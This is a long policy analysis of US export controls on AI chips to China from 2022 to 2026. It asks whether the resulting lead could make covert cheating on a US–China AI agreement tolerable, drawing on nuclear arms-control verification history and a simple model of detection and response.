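# US chip export controls as a margin against covert AI gains by China

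## What the chip controls restrict and what counts as cheating

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, and to the machinery for making the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, runs these controls and has revised them every year since. Officials justified them mainly on military grounds, but also wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that BIS repeated this phrase, which came from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, at a briefing in October 2022.

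Such a lead might also be useful if the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development. Each would worry that the other was secretly cheating, but a country far enough ahead could perhaps tolerate some undetected cheating because the cheater would still be behind. On this view, the margin is the part of the lead that a rival could secretly erode before the leader's security suffered. This is an interpretation, as those officials did not present the controls as a margin for a future agreement. A counterargument is that a country held far behind has more reason to cheat and to build its own chip industry. Judging either argument requires knowing what the controls cover and which of two different acts "cheating" refers to.

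### Why chips matter and how to count them

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, over and over, for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes more of the same arithmetic. An AI chip does many of these multiplications at once, and developers connect thousands of chips to do more. The total processing capacity available for this work is called compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with a cheap reasoning model. But *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from that winter by the research firm Rhodium Group, argued that developers with more chips would copy the new techniques and use them to build bigger models, and that efficiency therefore makes compute more valuable.

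Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis from a Washington think tank, includes an estimate that Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China that year. Nvidia's lead comes partly from CUDA, its software on which most AI programmers have built their own. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, using lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) from ASML in the Netherlands and other equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix of South Korea is a leading supplier. China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend line, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces on older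 lithography machines.

The US position in this chain is stronger than the locations of the factories suggest. CSIS identified four parts of it that US firms dominated: chip designs, chip design software, manufacturing equipment, and the components of that equipment. A factory in Taiwan depends on American tools. The US uses that dependence through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of equipment.

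Chips vary widely in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips. One H100e is the 8-bit processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. BIS uses its own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip built for Chinese customers, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and therefore counts as 0.15 H100e. This somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, because it has more and faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. H100-equivalents are therefore a decent guide to training capacity but a rougher one for other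 uses.

### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The first controls came out on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more on the speed-times-bits measure and had links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The second condition was meant to catch chips suited to large clusters and spare those in games consoles. CSIS pointed out that the licence requirement was in practice a ban, because officials would review applications with a presumption of denial.

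The same package also targeted China's ability to make its own chips. American equipment now needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with the newer, non-flat transistor designs. Similar thresholds applied to two kinds of memory chip. According to BIS's press release that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the equipment rules took effect at once, limits on "US persons" five days later, and the chip rules on 21 October. The limits barred US persons, who include American citizens and companies, from helping such factories without a licence.

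Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's processing speed but had slower links, so it did not meet the second test for restriction and stayed legal for a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November, applied the strictest controls to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it because buyers could otherwise have matched the power of a few forbidden chips by combining many small permitted ones. Sellers could ship a second, lower band of chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. This band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.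 The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density cutoffs.

BIS had also seen reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. To address the subsidiaries, BIS now required a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). BIS only asked for public comments on remote access, in which a company rents chips in a data centre abroad and uses them over a network.

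In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools. The new rules took effect on 2 December, with a compliance date of 31 December for most provisions, according to the agency's notice to exporters (BIS 2024). They added 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of chipmaking software, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. They also covered HBM for the first time, where its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* quotes this threshold from the rule. It covered every generation of HBM then in production, according to Rhodium Group. Huawei's Ascend chips relied on Korean HBM, so the memory rule directly affected how many of them China could make.

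Every change up to this point had tightened the controls, but the next two years were less consistent. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners would have had nearly unrestricted access, China and other embargoed countries would have had none, and all other countries would have had a capped supply with conditions. The rule would also have controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of the most advanced closed models. It never came into operation, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

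Policy on individual chips went back and forth over the same period. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and from December 2025 it also allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory, so each one counts as a full H100e, with a TPP more than three times the 2022 threshold. The government had become willing to license chips above the threshold without raising it. It is unclear how long that will last. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* from the end of November 2026, described a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and Chinese firms revising their plans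 because of it.

The most recent rule, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later, finally deals with remote access. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are going, if it knows that they will end up in a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model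 on 2,048 H800s in 2024, so a Chinese customer who stayed under the threshold would have well under half of that cluster.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though it exempts many shipments to American companies there. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

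### Breaking an American rule and breaking a promise

The rules above are all US law. Someone who obtains chips or tools in breach of them commits a control violation, which is what news reports about chip smuggling describe. But China never agreed to these rules. BIS called the 2022 chip control "unilateral" in the text of the rule, and China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November 2026 that it firmly opposed the remote-access measures. Chinese law does not forbid reselling smuggled chips, so a dealer in Shenzhen can break US law without breaking Chinese law.

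American officials have limited means of checking on exported goods inside China. They can ask to visit a buyer and see whether the goods are where the paperwork says, but the visit needs Beijing's cooperation. Under a policy that BIS adopted alongside the October 2022 rules, a buyer goes on an "Unverified List" if the host government holds up a check for 60 days. A further 60-day process can then move the buyer to the Entity List, which brings much heavier restrictions. Both listings penalize the company but give the United States no right to inspect anything.

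What counts as a violation also depends on the date. A Chinese firm that bought H800s in the summer of 2023 did so lawfully, but the same purchase that December would have needed a licence. The legality of remote access is less clear. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule contains "contestable" assertions about whether earlier remote access arrangements were legal, so lawyers may argue for some time over whether certain Chinese companies violated the controls or used a gap in them. This affects any attempt to measure covert gain, meaning the compute or capability that a rival acquires through undetected violations. Covert gain excludes lawful purchases, which have added a great deal to China's compute.

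Breaching a treaty is different from violating the chip controls, because it means breaking a limit on AI that a state has itself accepted, presumably in return for the other side accepting one too. No verified limit on AI exists between the United States and China, so there is no record of how often either country would breach one or how soon the other would notice. Evidence about violations of the chip controls therefore applies to treaty breaches only by analogy.

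In 2015, according to CSIS, the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. After direct sales ended, the university bought the banned Xeons through shell companies and used them to build new world-leading supercomputers. This is decent evidence that controlled chips are hard to follow once they leave the seller, and an inspector enforcing a treaty would face some of the same difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would keep to a treaty, because the university was evading a foreign rule it had never agreed to follow. A treaty would also change the odds of detection. It might come with inspections, which the export rules lack, and these would make chips harder to hide. But a government that had decided to cheat could use its own security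 services to hide them, with resources that no smuggling ring has.

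## Why Washington sought the largest possible lead

Before 2022, American officials generally thought it was enough to keep China a few years behind. They allowed sales of chipmaking equipment once it was old enough, so China could buy better equipment as the newest equipment improved. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the practice was to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best chip factories. Each generation made a chip's features one step smaller, such as from 0.35 to 0.25 microns.

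The two-generation lead was more an informal practice than a policy. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State told GAO that it was not their goal, although a senior export official had described the practice to the auditors in 2001 and Commerce's written comments mentioned it. No one had worked out whether two generations was enough. GAO found that the government had not studied the combined effect of the sales on national security, and had not completed a check since 1987 on what equipment China could get from other countries.

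The gap did not hold either. China's factories were seven to ten years behind American ones in 1986 but two years or less behind by 2002, because European, Japanese and American companies had set up plants there. The United States was the only member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 33-country export control group, that worried about China buying chipmaking equipment. In a 2008 update, GAO found that China was still only one generation behind.

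### From a fixed gap to an open-ended one

Three weeks before the first chip rules came out, Jake Sullivan rejected the "sliding scale" approach of staying a couple of generations ahead. In a speech on 16 September, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that this approach no longer suited the times and that he wanted as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, repeated the message two weeks later. In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the transcript of a public discussion, he said that the United States needed to try to "extend absolute advantage" and that it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could copy overnight.

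Capping the speed of exported chips creates a larger lead over time than selling chips that are a fixed number of years old. Suppose the best chips double in speed every two years. If the United States always sells four-year-old chips, the buyer's chips are always a quarter as fast as the best. If it instead caps speed at the level of today's best chips and never raises the cap, the buyer's chips are a quarter as fast after four years, an eighth after six and a sixteenth after eight. The 2022 controls also set fixed limits. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, wrote that the aim was to freeze the capabilities of China's chip industry in place. Under a freeze, the lead widens as long as American technology improves and China cannot make or smuggle better chips than the rules allow.

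Sullivan has since said that AI was a large part of his thinking. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he explained that his team believed before ChatGPT came out that computing power was central to an advantage in AI, and that the United States should therefore not sell chips just one generation behind its best. He may be giving AI more weight in hindsight, since the 2022 speech mentioned it only briefly. But Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, supports his account. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan recalled that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered most, as he had argued in print the year before.

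In practice, the government did not take the largest lead it could have had. Sullivan gave several reasons in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, also from late 2025. He feared that cutting China off completely would provoke severe retaliation, he wanted to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and he needed the support of allies and American companies. He called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. For instance, the administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment instead of using the foreign direct product rule to block their companies' sales. Buchanan would have gone further and would probably have restricted high-bandwidth memory years earlier.

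### Four reasons for wanting a lead

Officials and AI companies have given at least four reasons for wanting to stay ahead of China in chips. These reasons imply leads of very different sizes, though people often treat them as one.

BIS justified the October 2022 rules by the need to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Its stated concerns, which Rasser and Wolf quote, included weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous systems and human rights abuses. Kevin Wolf, Rasser's co-author and a former BIS official, saw no sign that the rules had a purely economic aim. He told Schneider and Zhang (2022), in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, that the rules were new in how far back they reached in the supply chain for weapons. Modern weapons depend on powerful computers, which depend on advanced chips, which depend on certain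 machines and on Americans to service them. These technologies are mostly used commercially. Sullivan later argued that the government could not simply allow the commercial uses, because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military and nobody could enforce a distinction between commercial and military use.

Keeping chips from China's military strictly requires only a limit on the computing power China has, not a lead of any particular size. A computer that can simulate a nuclear explosion is dangerous in Chinese hands whether American computers are twice or twenty times as fast. A few undetected violations could also defeat this purpose, because a fairly small number of smuggled chips could be enough for a military supercomputer.

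In July 2025, the government returned to the idea behind the sliding scale, a fixed lead, when it decided to license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that China could have America's "fourth best" chip but not its best, second-best or third-best, according to Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025). The government narrowed that lead in December, when it allowed the H200, which comes from the generation just before Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

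By contrast, Sullivan's speech and Chhabra's remarks imply no particular size for the lead, only that it should be as large as possible. At the extreme, such a lead becomes a monopoly. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, described to Lawfare a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would extend the lead, build superintelligence and then tell other countries what to do. Sullivan has not gone that far, and says he expects the two countries to keep competing without either winning outright. With an enormous lead, the United States could stay ahead despite a lot of Chinese cheating. But a government that always wants a larger lead has little reason to accept limits on its own AI development, and there would be no agreement with China without those limits.

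Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a lead would give the United States time to work on AI safety. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that export controls could create a "margin" between the two countries. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its own AI systems safe and still be in front. In an even race, he argued, neither side would have a reason to slow down. Buchanan also thinks the best defence of a compute lead is that it "buys us time", though he wanted to use the time to get AI into military and intelligence work.

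If the lead is meant as a reserve of time, it must cover the months needed for safety work or negotiation, plus whatever lead has to remain afterwards. Those months refer to capability lead, meaning how far one country's best AI models are ahead of the other's. Export controls act on the compute lead, which is how much more computing capacity one country has. A large compute lead does not automatically give a long capability lead, as Anthropic itself has had to explain.

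### Anthropic's case for 12 to 24 months

In *2028*, a policy essay published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a capability lead of 12 to 24 months. It estimated that the lead was then several months or more. Anthropic said that although Chinese developers had far less compute, they stayed close partly through talent, but mostly by smuggling chips, renting restricted chips in data centres abroad and copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accused them of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

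Anthropic argued that if the United States closed these routes, the shortage of compute would hold Chinese developers back properly. The lead would then tend to grow by itself, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and they can use their best models to help build the next ones.

The essay describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that new American models have in 2028. Anthropic says this would give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for AI. In the other, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

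Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help, shows how a lead of a few months might help defenders. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The lead helps only if defenders fix the bugs before China has a similar model.

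The estimate of 12 to 24 months is harder to assess because Anthropic does not show how it reached that figure. The estimate also assumes much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. The November 2026 rule on remote access deals with part of the problem, but chip controls affect distillation only indirectly. Anthropic argues that a developer still needs a certain amount of compute to make good use of the copied outputs.

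Anthropic also has money at stake. It competes with Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and the essay asks the government to help stop them from copying products like Anthropic's. This is a reason to seek independent evidence for Anthropic's figures, though Nvidia, which argues the opposite, has at least as much to gain from being believed.

### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers to fund its next designs. On this view, the United States is better off if China depends on American technology than if it learns to do without it.

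The Trump administration was slow to accept this. In April 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called for "strict and simple export controls", according to Fortune (2025). In May another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed a request from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to ease the rules, as reported in TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. But by July Lutnick was defending the H20 sales partly as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology. His "fourth best" remark combined the two ideas of selling China enough chips to keep it dependent and withholding any good enough to let it catch up.

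The strength of this argument depends largely on when AI becomes decisive. Amodei conceded that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030, which made the long run almost irrelevant. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* starts from the opposite assumption. If there is no clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail to preserve anything decisive while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market. Both positions treat the controls as a way of gaining a limited number of years, but they disagree about whether those years are the ones that matter. Models like Mythos Preview are evidence for Amodei's timetable.

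Sales may also not create dependence. A speaker at a briefing by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, estimated that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China had no plans to match it for two years. If so, H200 sales would mostly fill a gap that Huawei could not have filled. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. If that executive is right, China would buy the chips and still build its own industry.

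Even if dependence worked, it would not replace a margin. A supplier can threaten to cut off a customer for breaking an agreement only after discovering the violation, while a margin is supposed to help with undetected violations. Chips that China already has would also keep working after a cut-off. Amodei noted that renting chips over a network is less worrying in this respect, because the owner can withdraw access at once, whereas a company that has the chips can "make model after model".

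Other critics opposed the goal of a larger lead. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), which the think tank CNAS also published, argued that Sullivan had in effect stopped distinguishing between civilian and military uses of advanced chips, and that countries cannot easily use their position in a supply chain as a weapon. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, written just after Sullivan's speech, the trade specialist William Reinsch complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies. These companies rely on export revenue, and the country relies on them for future inventions, so controls could shrink the lead by slowing American innovation.

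Nvidia's growth since then makes Reinsch's worry look overdone, at least for AI chips. His point about civilian uses has held up better. In the summer of 2025, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, told Sullivan that the case for the controls had drifted. He said supporters had first focused on military applications, then on stopping China from building the most advanced AI models, and finally on the hope that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan denied wanting to deprive Chinese people of things like AI doctors, but he accepted that large language models had changed his team's view of what to restrict.

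### Whether officials meant the lead as a margin

None of the official statements from 2022 describes the lead as protection against secret cheating on an AI agreement. Sullivan did not mention such an agreement in his speech. He cited the controls on Russia as proof that export controls could hurt an adversary and wear down its forces. He said they had reduced Russia's military to using chips from dishwashers. Buchanan says that officials justified the chip rules by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that the rules made sense without any assumption about human-level AI. Officials preparing for an AI treaty would probably have started by assuming that AI would become powerful enough to need one.

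Sullivan told Labenz that powerful AI gave the United States and China reasons to talk directly about shared risks, which he called "kind of a modern version of arms control". His team had opened a dialogue with China on AI risk while the chip controls were in force, so he evidently thought the United States could hold a lead and negotiate at the same time. But when Labenz pointed out that data centres would be much harder to check than missile silos, Sullivan did not answer that the American lead would make up for this difficulty. He thought it was too soon to make firm declarations about strategic dominance, preferred to leave some ambiguity, and was sceptical of any grand bargain with China.

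In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he also said that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". That position rules out trading the controls away, but it is compatible with using the lead as a margin, which would require the controls to stay in place while an agreement was in force. However, easier access to chips is one of the most obvious things China could ask for in return for limiting its AI development.

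The best support for the margin interpretation comes from Anthropic. The company says talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large capability lead, and that such a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. But this is mainly a claim about bargaining power. A country with a large lead may negotiate better terms without being any better at detecting violations. Amodei did not expect much from treaties, and guessed in 2025 that they might make things 10 percent safer.

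His margin also had a different purpose, to let American companies slow down, and months used for that cannot also offset China's covert gains. Six months of extra safety work would use up all of a six-month lead, and would leave only six months of a 12-month lead to absorb whatever China gains in secret.

A lead could protect the United States against cheating even if nobody designed it to. But officials who wanted the largest possible lead had no need to work out how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had worked that out for the two generations that GAO asked about in 2002 either. Officials have also loosened controls for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In the 2025 trade talks, the United States agreed to scale back controls on chip design software, and officials defended such deals as necessary to get China to ease its own restrictions on rare earth magnets, according to Fortune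 (2025). If an AI agreement relied on the American lead to make undetected cheating tolerable, a trade dispute over magnets could reduce that protection while the agreement was still in force.

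## When a lead makes undetected cheating tolerable

American arms control officials under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter accepted that a treaty partner could get away with some cheating. They considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond effectively. *The politics of verification*, part of a 1985 book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes this definition as the core of the case for the SALT agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

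The best-known wording comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator under President Reagan, whom *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) quotes. Nitze said that if the Soviet Union broke a treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it in time to respond and "thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation". James Baker, a later secretary of state, added that the United States should also detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk.

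Reagan's officials called their standard "effective" rather than "adequate" because they also wanted to catch violations that mattered only politically. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, found that the two standards looked quite similar once officials had to defend a treaty in the Senate. One example is Nitze's testimony for the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. He admitted to senators that no verification regime could rule out hidden Soviet missiles, as Belcher (1988) reported in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*. But a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and it would become less reliable over time because the Soviet Union could not test-fire the missiles without giving itself away.

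### Why small violations did not matter much

Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the Soviet Union faced a "double bind", because cheating too small to detect would not change the military balance and cheating large enough to change it would be detected in time. Critics disputed both claims. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Soviet Union had not been deterred and that its violations were often militarily significant, giving the example of a new long-range missile, the SS-25.

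SIPRI pointed out that the double bind also assumes very large arsenals of roughly equal strength, so that only an enormous secret effort could upset the balance. One proposal of the time for ending the production of nuclear explosives would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret production equal to 1 percent of the American stockpile a year, which was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. When each side had 30,000 warheads, this might not have mattered militarily, but SIPRI doubted that any government could explain it to the Senate.

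American officials tolerated Soviet cheating because extra warheads were worth little to a country that already had thousands, not because the United States was ahead.

The closest precedent for a margin is New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The defence secretary assured senators in a letter, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating. He cited the treaty's verification and the resilience of American forces. Submarines at sea would survive an attack however many extra warheads Russia had, and the United States could quickly put more warheads on its own missiles. Gottemoeller (2010), who had led the negotiations for the United States, told senators in *Congressional Testimony on the New START Treaty* that even large-scale cheating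 would not affect the submarines and bombers.

This supports part of the margin idea, that a country able to absorb the effects of cheating does not need to catch all of it. But the American margin in 2010 consisted of spare room on missiles for more warheads and submarines that Russia could not destroy, and neither depended on having more weapons than Russia. It is much less obvious that a 12-month lead in AI protects a country in the same way.

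### Who decides what is adequate

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no seismologist had calculated that seven visits were enough and three were too few. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

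Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, takes this point from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who first studied these disputes as a student, in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), and later wrote a book on them. In Daley's account, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which opponents of a test ban assumed would be easy and supporters assumed would be hard. According to a summary from the bookseller Mighty Ape, Gallagher's book concludes that the usual American assumptions about verification got in the way of stable agreements.

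Some recent evidence supports this. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) scored how intensively various treaties verify compliance. Treaties on high-risk subjects scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while Open Skies, which let its members fly over each other's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk treaties. The researchers thought politics explained these exceptions better than risk did.

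Daley applies the standard to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both countries would keep developing AI, so the agreement would provide warning but not cap either country's AI abilities. The two governments would still have to agree on how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly.

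He expects these questions to become harder to settle over time. He takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman the problem that inspections expose secrets, which leads each country to restrict access. This leaves doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more access.

A lead could in principle slow this cycle, because a government that can safely miss a medium-sized violation can accept fewer inspections, which are also easier for the other side to accept. This is probably the most useful thing a lead could do for an AI agreement. But it works only if the government is willing to tell its legislature that it expects to miss some cheating, and Gallagher's history gives little reason to expect the legislature to take that calmly.

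### The argument and its four premises

The tolerance argument, when applied to AI, assumes that the United States is ahead when an agreement begins, that a covert project gains ground slowly, that the United States notices the project before the lead is gone, and that it can then respond effectively. If all four assumptions are true, the cheater is still behind when the response takes effect.

The lead has to be in capability, and it has to be one that China cannot erase in a day. A covert project that trains its own models closes the gap month by month, while stealing the weights of the best American model would close most of it at once. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, pair strong chip controls with "very strong cybersecurity" when they discuss what would preserve the American lead. Chip controls alone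 would still help by leaving China short of the compute to run a stolen model widely, but they would not prevent the theft.

A covert project is likely to be slow, because it would have fewer chips than an open one and hiding them would cost money. Woolf notes that a state which conceals forbidden weapons may also lose confidence in them. But Nitze's point about missile tests does not carry over to AI, because a missile has to fly where satellites and radar can see it, whereas a developer can test a model inside the building where it was trained. A covert project could also use algorithms that other developers publish, so it would get faster as those algorithms improved, even if it never obtained another chip.

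Whether the United States would notice in time depends heavily on the project's size. Daley thinks large training runs are reasonable to monitor because they need many chips and a lot of power, and leave evidence before the model is finished. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would be about a fifth of that size. They also compared three tasks an agreement would involve: controlling the chips in monitored data centres, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

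Devices inside the chips could help detect cheating sooner. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters that count a chip's calculations, are the least developed. Ansari thinks these devices should meet the standard that international nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering must leave visible signs but need not be impossible. Adequate verification likewise allows a cheater to succeed for a while, as long as someone finds out soon enough.

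Detection can also come too late to be useful. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". Even if the United States closed the data centre, the copies would still work.

### Whether the leader would respond

The premise about responding to cheating has the worst historical record. According to Woolf, many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought that the United States would do nothing even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating, because it lacked either the forces or the political will. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* likewise complained that the Soviet Union had kept the gains from its violations and suffered no comparable loss. Carnegie Endowment (2010), discussing nuclear disarmament, similarly concluded that even perfect verification would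 leave the problem of defeating a state that chose to break the ban.

The INF Treaty shows that several years can pass between first learning of a violation and any response that could offset it. On-site inspections ended in 2001. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the United States became aware of a problem with Russia's compliance after 2010 and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that as late as December 2017, American officials had only begun to consider military responses such as new missiles of their own.

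Governments sometimes avoid knowing about a violation because they would then have to act. Ford's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* (2011) gives several cases from his work on verification at the State Department and earlier. In the 1990s there were many reports that China had sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Confirming them would have required sanctions under American law, and for years the State Department maintained that the evidence was not good enough. President Clinton said in 1998 that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure" on officials to fudge the facts. To get a 1994 deal to stop North Korea from producing many more nuclear weapons, his administration also set aside intelligence that the country probably already had one or two.

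The North Korean decision was defensible, and a country with a margin would likewise let a small violation go for the sake of a larger benefit. But this habit is dangerous if the margin is finite. A government that believes it has a 12-month lead has an excuse to ignore each new piece of evidence, so the lead could slow its response.

### A simple model

A simple model illustrates how these premises depend on one another, though its inputs are not estimates. Let L be the lead in months when an agreement begins. Let r be the covert project's speed relative to normal frontier progress, so that at r = 0.2 the project takes five months to make one month of normal progress. Let D be the months until the leader detects the project and R the further months until an effective response. The covert project then gains r × (D + R) months of progress before the response stops it.

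If the agreement lets the leader keep advancing at the normal pace, as Daley's would, the leader makes D + R months of progress over the same period. The cheater's net gain on the leader is (r − 1) × (D + R), which is negative whenever r is below 1, so the lead grows. With L = 12, D + R = 36 and r = 0.5, the lead goes from 12 months to 30 despite three years of successful cheating.

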